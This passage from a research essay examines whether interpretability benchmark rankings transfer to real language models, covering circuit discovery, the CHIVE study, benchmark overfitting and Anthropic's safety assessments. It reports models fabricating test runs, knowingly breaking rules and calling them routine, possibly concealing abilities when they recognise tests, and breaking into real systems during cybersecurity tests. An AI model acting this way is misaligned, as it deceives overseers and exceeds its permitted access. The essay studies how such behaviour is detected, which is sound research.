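| Uniform gradient sampling (a learned mask) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
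| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Node attribution with IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Excluding the random circuits, seven methods have a score in every column. Their ranks in the planted network and in Gemma-2 are below, with tied methods sharing the average rank.

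| Method | Planted | Gemma-2 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EAP, mean | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 4.5 | 2 | 6.25 |
| Information flow routes | 4.5 | 7 | 6.25 |
| Node attribution with IG | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Node attribution | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18.5, so

ρ = 1 − 6(18.5)/(7 × 48) ≈ 0.67

Correcting for the tie doesn't change the rounded figure. The same tie-corrected calculation gives 0.67 for Qwen-2.5, 0.62 for Llama-3.1 and 0.47 for GPT-2. With all ten methods, the correlation is 0.65 for Qwen-2.5 and −0.03 for GPT-2. GPT-2's correlation drops largely because exact edge patching, which measures the effect of each swap directly, came last in the planted network and first in GPT-2.

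These figures suggest partial transfer, but the evidence is weak. Randomly ordering seven methods would give a correlation of at least 0.67 about 6% of the time. The methods are also closely related, and much of the agreement arises because scoring connections usually works better than scoring components. Among the four versions of EAP alone, the correlation between the planted network and Gemma-2 is only 0.2.

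Scores for the same seven methods agree much more closely across the real models, with a correlation of at least 0.93 between any two models. This doesn't show that planting the circuit lowers the agreement, because the score changes too. The planted column measures whether a method found the right connections, while the other columns measure whether its circuit behaves like the model.

MIB includes a second behavioural score, which rewards circuits for strengthening the right answer instead of matching the whole model. When the seven methods are ranked by each score on the same real model, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.85 to 0.89 for three of the models, but only 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. Changing the score can therefore change a ranking as much as moving from a planted network to a real one.

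The behavioural scores may also be biased against some methods. Mueller and colleagues tested every circuit by swapping in activations from counterfactual inputs, which they expected to favour methods that search with the same kind of swap. This could explain why EAP with mean activations came second in the planted network but did much worse than the counterfactual version on real models. If so, the planted ranking might be more accurate.

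### Where the planted ranking would mislead

EAP-IG with activations, which did best in the planted network, also did well on this task in real models. It had the lowest distance, or tied for it, in three of them and was within 0.01 of the best in GPT-2. It did worse on the harder of two sets of school science questions, where its distance for Llama-3.1 was 0.37, compared with 0.18 for plain EAP. EAP-IG with inputs, which Mueller and colleagues consider the best method on average, tied for sixth in the planted network.

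A method can also do well in a planted network but poorly in natural models. Information flow routes tied with EAP-IG with inputs in the planted network but did worse than random circuits in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

The results for exact edge patching are more troublesome because they challenge the claim that failing a planted test is informative. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, in which a method that can't find the circuits won't give faithful results in the best language models. Exact patching did worse than random in the planted network, yet that result wouldn't have justified rejecting it for GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow, so its failure may reflect the computing budget more than the method. In Qwen-2.5, it did badly, as the planted result would have predicted.

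### The missing cells

Mueller and colleagues didn't include ACDC or subnetwork probing in MIB, so the only part of Gupta and colleagues' ranking tested on these models is the comparison between plain EAP and EAP-IG. In InterpBench, a randomly chosen EAP-IG score beats a randomly chosen EAP score about 89% of the time. In MIB, the activations version of EAP-IG has a lower distance than plain EAP in five of the 11 combinations of real model and task, ties in three and loses in three. All three losses are on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the largest model. The planted networks perform simple algorithmic tasks, so results on them may predict little about how methods perform on such questions.

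Newer methods have the opposite gap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams submitted eight circuit discovery methods to MIB. The published results include scores for the best of these on real models but not on planted cases. One of them, which traces whole paths through the network, does not transfer reliably even between real models. On the same indirect-object task, its distance was 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

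MIB's other track, which has no planted network, tests whether methods can locate a particular variable in a model's activations, such as the continent a city is on. Two entries that used nonlinear transformations beat the previous best method on Llama-3.1, raising the average score on the continent variable from 75% to 83–84%. But Arad and colleagues caution that very flexible methods can appear to find variables that the model doesn't use. Researchers could check for this by building a planted network without the variable and seeing whether a method still appears to find it.

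### How CHIVE finds natural behaviour with a checkable cause

Circuit discovery uses short, formulaic prompts even when the model is real. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted to test tools on behaviour that nobody had planted, in ordinary conversations. They built a pipeline called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. The target model, such as Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT, answers each of about 4,700 prompts 30 times. More than 90% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
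2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single answer.
3. An agent edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. After each edit, the target model answers another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge rates how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

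In one case, a user asked Gemma to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). Gemma gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, the error appeared in only one answer. The original names had apparently led the model to treat "max" as the highest possible result.

Karvonen and colleagues base the answer key only on the measured effects of the edits, because many of the agent's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and they discard cases in between. With 30 answers per prompt, the difference between two rates can have a standard error of about 13 points, so the wide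 gap means few claims are mislabelled by chance.

The false claims are plausible because each describes an edit the agent considered worth testing. The researchers also removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that didn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then estimates the probability that each claim is true. It receives the conversation, a description of the behaviour, how often the behaviour occurs and the proposed edit. In the tool conditions, it can also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE. It can't edit the prompt or change the model's activations, because that would amount to running the experiment it is supposed to predict.

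### Three tools that added nothing

None of the tools improved on reading the conversation. The table gives the AUC for three predictors on the Gemma claims.

| Information given to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
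| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the differences are tiny. Gemini did much worse with the autoencoder, and somewhat worse with the SAE.

The accuracy results are similar. Given only the conversation, Opus 4.8 was right about 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. With the natural-language autoencoder, it was right about 63% and 81%. Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of claims of each kind, fell from about 73.5% to 71.5%. The tool mainly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect.

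Karvonen and colleagues tried to make the tools work by varying the number of calls and the number of tokens that the predictor could inspect, but the change in AUC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. They improved the prompts by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight. They also repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, on a version of it that reasons before answering, and on all 4,433 Gemma claims without the quality filters. No tool helped in any of these tests.

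A predictor can apparently learn useful information that isn't in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model on thousands of other CHIVE investigations, so that each could predict its own responses to edits. On the unfiltered claims, the larger model beat Opus 4.8 by 0.033 in AUC. The gap is small, but it suggests the tools didn't fail merely because Opus had already reached the highest possible score.

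### What the tools told the predictor

The tools did influence the predictor's answers. In one conversation, Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. From the conversation, Opus gave a 25% probability to the claim that Gemma would give the same explanation if it saw the fragment without the surrounding code. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never decompiled code, which suggested a memorised association. Opus raised its estimate to 72%, and the claim was true.

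In another case, Gemma needed to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a channel. It filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder produced descriptions about famous streamers, and Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a well-known name and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Helpful and misleading cases like these roughly cancelled out.

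To find out why the outputs weren't more useful, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the autoencoder's descriptions for any statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. The descriptions that the predictor had requested contained such a statement for only three (0.6%) of the 479 true claims, where there was a real causal relationship to report. Searching the descriptions of every token raised this to 1.2%.

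Vaguer clues were much more common. The judge found at least one in 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. On their own, these clues predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.60. But adding them to the prediction from the conversation raised its AUC by only 0.001, which suggests that most of the information in them was already available from the conversation.

### Why planted behaviours might be easier

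Karvonen and colleagues chose the three tools because all had helped in auditing games, where an investigator tries to uncover a model's hidden behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), for example, used a model finetuned to pursue an objective that it concealed. The earlier record for SAEs is mixed, however, since they added little in AuditBench.

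The researchers think that planted behaviours are easier to detect because they show up as content that doesn't belong in the conversation. With a Taboo model, an investigator can look at the concepts active as the model begins its reply and pick out one that nobody has mentioned, which is often the secret word. Similar strategies work on the models from the 2025 auditing game, which fits the finding that narrow finetuning leaves readable traces.

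In CHIVE, the cause is usually something in the prompt that doesn't stand out as foreign, such as a parameter name. The predictor already has access to this feature but must determine whether it, rather than something else in the prompt, produced the behaviour. A tool that lists the concepts present in an activation may not provide this information.

This explanation is plausible, and the scarcity of causal statements supports it, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test it directly. Their evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of planting, because the task changed too. In an auditing game, the investigator has to identify the hidden behaviour, whereas in CHIVE the predictor knows the behaviour and has to judge one proposed cause. A tool could be good for the first task and useless for the second, even on the same model.

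The Pando benchmark suggests that the task matters. It pairs planted rules with a prediction task, which is closer to CHIVE's task than to an auditing game, and SAEs gave no reliable benefit there either. CHIVE's negative result for SAEs may therefore not depend on a difference between planted and natural behaviour. Pando's result doesn't cover activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders.

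A cleaner comparison would apply the CHIVE procedure to planted behaviours that depend on ordinary features of the prompt. If the tools still failed, the task would be the more likely reason, but if they succeeded, Karvonen and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger.

### Whether the test was fair to the tools

Samuel Marks, who led the 2025 auditing game and supervised the work on CHIVE, called it a fair test in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the researchers' post about the paper. The result lowered his opinion of the tools' usefulness and reliability, but he argued that CHIVE favours behavioural methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The researchers obtain every answer by editing a prompt, so each cause has to be something they can edit.

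Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where such edits are difficult or impossible. For example, a model might avoid causing serious harm only because it suspects a test. Researchers could check this by making the test more realistic, but it is hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. A model might also give answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice, even though the model represents them as flawed.

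This is a reasonable objection to treating CHIVE as a verdict on interpretability in general, but it doesn't fully account for the result. Some of CHIVE's causes are hard to guess from the conversation, and Marks thought the tools might have helped with those. For example, a model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and gave the show's popularity as its reason. When the researchers moved the show from first place to last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers. A tool could have revealed that the model was paying unusual attention to the first item.

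Another commenter suggested that many of these behaviours come from simple correlations in the training data. For example, lists of television shows may tend to begin with the best one. If so, there may be little reasoning inside the model for a tool to find, and deliberate deception could be easier to detect. The post accepts that more sophisticated behaviours might have clearer internal representations, but a tool's failure on simpler behaviours doesn't show that they do.

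Defenders could also say that the tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at judging them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural-language autoencoder to explain strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five guesses at its cause. In every case, the reported cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

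This weakens the claim that the autoencoder had found something unexpected. But there were only four cases, and the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guesses easier. The result also doesn't cover scanning thousands of conversations for behaviour that nobody has noticed yet, which the researchers regard as a separate use.

### Planted hints and ordinary questions

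Researchers can also plant a cause in the prompt instead of in the model. They add a hint to an exam question, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and check whether removing the hint changes the model's answer. If it does, a faithful explanation of the answer should mention the hint.

Hase and Potts used this approach in their 2026 paper *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, which aims to make a model's written reasoning a better guide to its behaviour. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 points on a more general set of benchmark questions. This comparison is closer than the one between CHIVE and the auditing games because it tests the same method on both planted and more general causes, though the questions still differ. It shows that the size of a benefit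 may not transfer, but with only one method it can't show whether a ranking of methods would.

One reason for the difference may be that a planted hint is an obvious explanation for a model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues showed Opus 4.8 conversations in which a user stated an opinion about a personal dispute and the model agreed. When they asked why the model had reached its verdict, Opus attributed it to the user's opinion every time. This explanation was wrong in half the cases, because the model would have given the same verdict without the opinion.

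Training on natural behaviour transferred better in the other direction. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of CHIVE's edits on its own answers, then asked it whether removing a hint would change its answer. Although the training included no hint questions, accuracy rose from chance (50%) to about 87% for the users' opinions and 65% for the exam hints. This probably wasn't due to introspection, since Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same kind of data about Qwen, predicted the effects of CHIVE's edits on Qwen's answers as well as Qwen did.

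## What repeated use does to a benchmark

A benchmark's ranking of methods may match their ranking on real models when the benchmark first comes out, but stop matching once researchers use it to develop new methods. They try many variants and build on the ones that score well. Some of the improvement may then be specific to the benchmark, a problem called overfitting. There are three kinds of overfitting, and only one is easy to avoid with a synthetic benchmark.

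### Three kinds of overfitting

The most familiar kind is overfitting to the test samples. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a method that are all equally good. Each score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.009, about what Chanin measured for SCR and TPP at their standard settings. The variant with the highest score is simply the luckiest. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so

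expected advantage of the winner = 1.87 × 0.009 ≈ 0.017

If the team published the winning variant's score, readers would see an improvement of 0.017 where there was none. This false gain grows slowly with the number of variants tried. With 78 variants, the multiplier is about 2.4 and the false gain is about 0.022.

Synthetic data makes it easy to correct for the winner's luck, because a generator can produce new test samples with almost no effort. If the team scores the winner again on fresh samples, the advantage that came from luck disappears on average.

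Fresh samples don't help with overfitting to the data-generating process. Suppose the 20 variants would do equally well on real models but differ in how well they suit the generator, again with a standard deviation of 0.009. The best variant has the same expected advantage of 0.017, but it keeps that advantage on every new sample because it really is better on that generator. The advantage disappears only when the variant is used on a real language model.

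The third kind can occur before anyone else has used the benchmark. Researchers who develop a method and a benchmark together may unintentionally fit the benchmark to the method. They often start from a problem that existing methods handle badly, so it is natural to build test data that contains it. Costa and colleagues, for instance, tested Matching Pursuit SAEs on a small tree of features with the geometry they had designed the method for. This was a sensible check that the method worked as intended, but it was a poor test of which architecture is best in general.

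### What happened to ImageNet

The best evidence on repeated use comes from image classification. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning classifiers against the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images to check how much of the progress was genuine. They followed the original procedure closely, taking Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and hiring online workers to check the labels.

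Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Among more than 60 models, the one that had ranked first came third, the one that had ranked fourth came first, and the early network AlexNet was 64th both times. A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

The slope is evidence against overfitting to the test images. Overfitting should have made later models lose the most accuracy, since they had benefited from more years of tuning. Instead, each extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, because accuracies returned almost to their original levels when they used only the easiest images they had collected.

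Later that year, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a competition, but their scores on a hidden part decide the winner. If they overfit, their visible scores should be higher than their hidden ones. Even in competitions with tens of thousands of entries, the difference was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. The main exceptions were competitions where the test set was very small or wasn't divided at random.

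The Kaggle study compares scores and deliberately leaves out changes in rank. When many entries have nearly the same score, a little noise can reorder them even if nobody has overfitted. The study therefore supports the claim that reusing test samples does little harm, but not the stronger claim that rankings are stable.

### Rankings on a different dataset

Recht and colleagues tried to keep the new data as similar as possible to the old, while Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, made theirs deliberately different. They matched ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but chose classes that don't appear in ImageNet and took the pictures from a web crawl. They labeled the pictures by matching captions to definitions of the class names rather than having people do it, which made the labels much noisier.

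They then trained nine well-known architectures from scratch on the new dataset. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the architectures ranked in the same order. Each also improved on earlier architectures by roughly as much as it had on ImageNet. This is stronger evidence than a new test set could provide, because it suggests the architectures themselves were better, not just the particular networks trained on ImageNet.

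The result is less surprising because the researchers chose nine landmark architectures from a decade of progress. Many were separated by large gaps in accuracy, so only a large interaction between architecture and dataset could have reordered them. Salaudeen and Hardt note that an earlier study of smaller, older datasets found a strong correlation with ImageNet accuracy but rankings that matched less closely. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) reports correlations of 0.76 to 0.93 between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on new image sets.

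Rankings of language models have been less stable. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked about 55 models using every possible selection of tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt likewise warns that the stability of the ImageNet era doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks. Adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the strongest ones.

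Another cause of instability is that some models have been trained more than others for a particular test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that two mathematics benchmarks ranked the same models quite differently. They then trained every model on each benchmark, first with one labelled example and then by rewarding answers that matched the model's most common answer, and the two rankings became much more similar.

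Salaudeen and Hardt gave every architecture the same tuning budget on the new dataset, since designs developed for ImageNet didn't train well there without adjustment. A fair comparison of interpretability methods also requires tuning each one equally on the language model. If researchers tune an SAE architecture carefully for synthetic data and then use standard settings on a language model, its rank may drop because of the settings rather than the architecture.

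### Why ImageNet is a favourable comparison

ImageNet is close to the best case for ranking transfer. The old and new test sets both contained real photographs and used the same task, so a model that recognised objects well could be expected to do well on both. Both sets were also labelled, so researchers could measure accuracy directly. The models ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

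A synthetic benchmark for interpretability has few of these advantages. Its activations come from a formula, so moving from it to a language model is a much bigger change than moving from one set of photographs to another. Researchers know the features only in the synthetic data, so they must rely on proxy metrics for the real model. They also tend to compare only a handful of methods, often with small differences between them.

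The size of a synthetic test set can also be misleading. One of the problematic Kaggle competitions had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so Roelofs and colleagues treated its test set as very small. Similarly, 200 million activations from SynthSAEBench all come from one generator. They are enough to measure how well an SAE does on that generator, but the number of generators matters more for judging how well it does on other data. The Kaggle study's suggested minimum of 10,000 test examples doesn't help if they all share the same artificial assumptions.

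### Optimism about one's own method

Researchers who introduce a method usually also choose how to test it. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, surveyed papers on classification methods published in seven leading journals from 2010 to 2012. Of the 55 papers they found that compared at least two methods on real data, 43 introduced a new method.

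In all 43 papers that introduced a method, the researchers described it as better than the others or at least competitive. The other 12 papers only compared existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

This doesn't show that any particular comparison was unfair. Researchers rarely write papers about new methods that fail, and journals rarely publish them, so most published methods would look good even if everyone tested them honestly. But some of those methods will have done well by luck or because the test happened to suit them.

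Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) showed in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* how easily a simulation can make a useless method look good. They invented AINET, a small modification of an established prediction method called the elastic net. AINET sounded sensible, but they expected no benefit from it. Before running any simulations, they published a plan with 128 scenarios and four competing methods. Under that plan, AINET and the elastic net performed almost identically.

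They then looked for ways to make AINET win:

1. They changed the data-generating process so that few variables mattered and one effect was nonlinear. AINET now beat ordinary logistic regression in some conditions.
2. It was still hardly better than the elastic net, so they removed the elastic net from the comparison.
3. They reported only the conditions with little data per variable, where AINET looked best.

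A researcher could defend each change with a respectable excuse, such as that AINET was meant for small datasets or that the journal wanted a shorter paper. The experiment shows what is possible, but not how often it happens. Pawel and colleagues stress that researchers usually do such things without intending to mislead anyone.

### Who builds interpretability benchmarks

Interpretability researchers have much of the same freedom. When each team builds a new dataset for its own paper, nobody has time to overfit to the test samples, but the team can easily choose data that suit its method. A shared benchmark such as SynthSAEBench makes this harder because later researchers can't change the data. The drawback is that many teams may then search for methods that do well on the same generator.

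Benchmark builders sometimes publish results that don't favour their own methods. Wu and colleagues built AxBench, and their own method, ReFT-r1, didn't come first in either of its tasks. Karvonen, who led the work on activation oracles, also led the CHIVE study, in which the oracles added nothing. These cases are reassuring, but they are too few to show how often builders report such results.

SynthSAEBench gave Matryoshka SAEs a modified training objective and reported the change openly. Pawel and colleagues list selective tuning as a questionable practice when researchers use it to get the result they want. There is no sign of that motive here, and SynthSAEBench wasn't built to promote a new architecture. But Korznikov and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs without the change and ranked them last on the same data, so even well-intentioned tuning might affect which method wins.

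### Automated search

AI systems can now try far more variants than a human researcher would. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to improve the investigator on Pando. It tried 78 variants in about 25.5 hours for roughly $600. The agent could test its ideas only on car-buying models that gave no explanations. The researchers checked its improvements on the other scenarios and on models trained to give false explanations.

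The table compares RelP, the best method in the original tests, with the agent's final version. Both scores are percentages, and F1 measures how well each method identified the fields that mattered.

| Models | Accuracy, RelP | Accuracy, final version | F1, RelP | F1, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car buying, used for the search | 80.7 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 85.0 |
| Other scenarios | 79.2 | 80.6 | 77.5 | 80.5 |
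| False explanations | 78.7 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 |

The gains are largest on the models used for the search, as one would expect from mild overfitting. But the accuracy figures have margins of error of 2 to 4 points, so the pattern could be due to chance. The agent mostly refined existing ideas. It discarded more than 45 attempts, including some that used SAE features and attention weights, and never found a new source of information inside the model.

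The check on other scenarios is useful but limited, because all of Pando's models follow decision trees over ten named fields. A method that exploits this structure would pass every test in the table. For example, one of the agent's improvements was to have a program propose candidate rules, which probably helps much less when a behaviour isn't caused by a short rule.

Chanin's automated search on SynthSAEBench is a more worrying case. It found an encoder whose gain in F1 was far too large to be noise, but which brought no clear benefit on language models. Overfitting to the generator would produce this pattern, but so would a real improvement that the metrics for language models were too noisy to detect. The result is therefore a reason to suspect overfitting, but doesn't prove it.

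### Hidden generators and neutral comparisons

The organisers of a synthetic benchmark could adapt Kaggle's hidden scores as one remedy. They could publish one version of the generator for development and keep another, with secret settings, for the final ranking. For SAEs, the hidden version might change how often features fire, how much they overlap or how deep the hierarchy is. Developers could still use the public version to find out why a method fails, which is the main advantage of synthetic data.

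Hidden settings can't expose a weakness shared by the public and hidden versions of a benchmark. If features are fixed directions in both, a method that assumes this will do well on both. A better test would use held-out generators with different structures, such as one where related features point in similar directions or one where some features lie on curved surfaces. A ranking that held across several such generators would be more credible than one that held across small changes to a single generator.

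Organisers would also need to limit how often each team can submit. Every reported score reveals something about the hidden generators, and an automated agent with unlimited attempts could exploit this quickly. The Kaggle results suggest that such leaks do little harm when the test set is large, but three or four hidden generators amount to a small test set.

Publishing a plan in advance, as Pawel and colleagues did, would make it harder to change the competing methods or the score after seeing the results. This works less well for simulations than for clinical trials, because researchers can easily run a simulation many times in private and register the plan only when they like the outcome. Pawel and colleagues therefore also suggest having one group generate the data and another analyse them, or hiding the methods' names until the analysis is settled. Researchers could also report how the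 ranking changes under other reasonable designs, and Pawel and colleagues point to a technique for this that Nießl and colleagues used in 2022.

None of this ensures that every method is applied with equal skill. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* describes three conditions for a neutral comparison. The comparison must be the main purpose of the paper, the researchers must have no favourite and be about equally experienced with all the methods, and they must choose the data, methods and scores for good reasons. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because the people who know a method best are usually its developers. One solution is for experts in rival methods to work together, as they did in a comparison of two techniques for fitting curves.

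This approach would suit the dispute over Matryoshka SAEs. The two teams that trained them on SynthSAEBench could agree on the number of latents, the tuning budget and the score, and train all the architectures together. They could then repeat the comparison on a generator that neither team designed.

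## What evidence would justify using these rankings in safety decisions

Even a neutral comparison only shows which method does best on a benchmark. Whether that method is good enough for a safety decision depends on its intended use and what happens if it is wrong. Anthropic already cites interpretability findings when it assesses the risks of its new models.

### How interpretability findings enter decisions now

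Anthropic publishes a system card describing its tests of each new model, and regular risk reports that argue for an overall level of risk. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, researchers gave a Claude-based agent a natural-language autoencoder and a set of transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model. The agent looked for places where the model's writing differed from its internal state. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

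The researchers describe ten patterns. In some cases the model apparently recognised a test without saying so, left out a caveat it considered important, or knowingly broke a rule and described the action as routine. They report seeing similar things in earlier models and say they "do not find any of these to be indicators of significant misalignment concerns".

The tool's contribution is hard to judge. In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one version won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The autoencoder's output described this as a fabrication. A reader could already tell from the transcript that the runs never happened, so the tool added only the claim that the model knew this. In another example, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. The autoencoder's output described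 this as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated", though nobody had mentioned a test. The text doesn't state this, but a careful reader might also have suspected that the conversation was artificial.

It would help to give the same agent the same transcripts without the autoencoder and count how many of the findings it still reaches. Anthropic gives no such comparison for this analysis. The CHIVE paper, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, by a team mostly from Anthropic, acknowledges that most case studies in system cards lack one. It suggests that future investigations separate what the transcript shows from what only the tool reveals.

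They also point out that a claim about a model's beliefs often implies a claim about what caused its behavior. If a tool indicates that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission check, this is reassuring only if the model would have left the check alone had it considered the bypass illegitimate. The three tools tested in CHIVE didn't help predict what a model would have done under different conditions, so the researchers treat causal claims based on such tools as at most suggestive.

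Anthropic has sometimes been less cautious. In the summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that interpretability analyses of the model's reckless actions "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported interpretability findings as a statistic. cheema (2026) explains the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' output connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

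In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both widespread and unknown. One of the four supporting arguments is its alignment assessment, which includes the interpretability work. In an earlier report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed exercises with model organisms and exploratory interpretability under the claim that the model couldn't undermine the assessment.

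Anthropic's argument relies partly on tests in which models were bad at acting covertly, but a model that recognised the tests might have been hiding its ability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says the findings from natural-language autoencoders make this possibility somewhat less worrying, but that evaluation awareness could still undermine the alignment assessment much more than Anthropic allows.

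Interpretability doesn't seem to have driven the latest change in Anthropic's overall rating. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after discovering that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Outsiders also have little opportunity to check how much Anthropic relied on interpretability tools. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the independent evaluator METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. They couldn't have run a transcript-only comparison themselves because they lacked the underlying transcripts and activations.

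### Choosing a tool and trusting its silence

A researcher choosing a tool to investigate a strange transcript can tolerate some mistakes. If a benchmark ranks the wrong tool first, they lose time and may follow a few false leads, but they can check each lead by other means. In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked leads from the autoencoder using other interpretability methods and varied prompts.

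An auditor who concludes that a model is safe because a tool found nothing has no lead to check. If the tool missed something, the error may not come to light until the model has done harm. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a hidden problem. Let *s* be the tool's detection rate, and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm on a sound model. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of a problem becomes

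p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that *p* and *f* are both 10%, and that the tool finds 90% of planted behaviours. A negative result would lower the chance of a problem from 10% to 1.2% if the tool did equally well on natural behaviours, but only to 8.0% if it found 30% of them. In the second case, an auditor who relied on the benchmark would put the remaining risk at 1.2% when it was actually 8.0%.

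The tool's rank doesn't appear in this formula. A tool could be the best of 20 on both planted and natural behaviours and still miss most of the natural ones. So a ranking that carries over from planted to natural behaviours can be a good reason to choose a tool, but it can't justify trusting the tool when it finds nothing. That requires knowing what fraction of real problems the tool detects.

Behavioural monitoring had flagged the Mythos 5.1 transcripts as concerning before the agent examined them. The analysis was therefore a way to understand known incidents, and it provides little evidence about whether other transcripts that looked innocent contained hidden problems.

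Some positive findings need as much caution as a result where the tool finds nothing. If a tool's output suggests that a model believed it had permission, a developer might classify an incident as a misunderstanding and stop investigating. If that interpretation is wrong, the effect is much the same as if the tool had missed the problem.

### A surrogate that misled doctors

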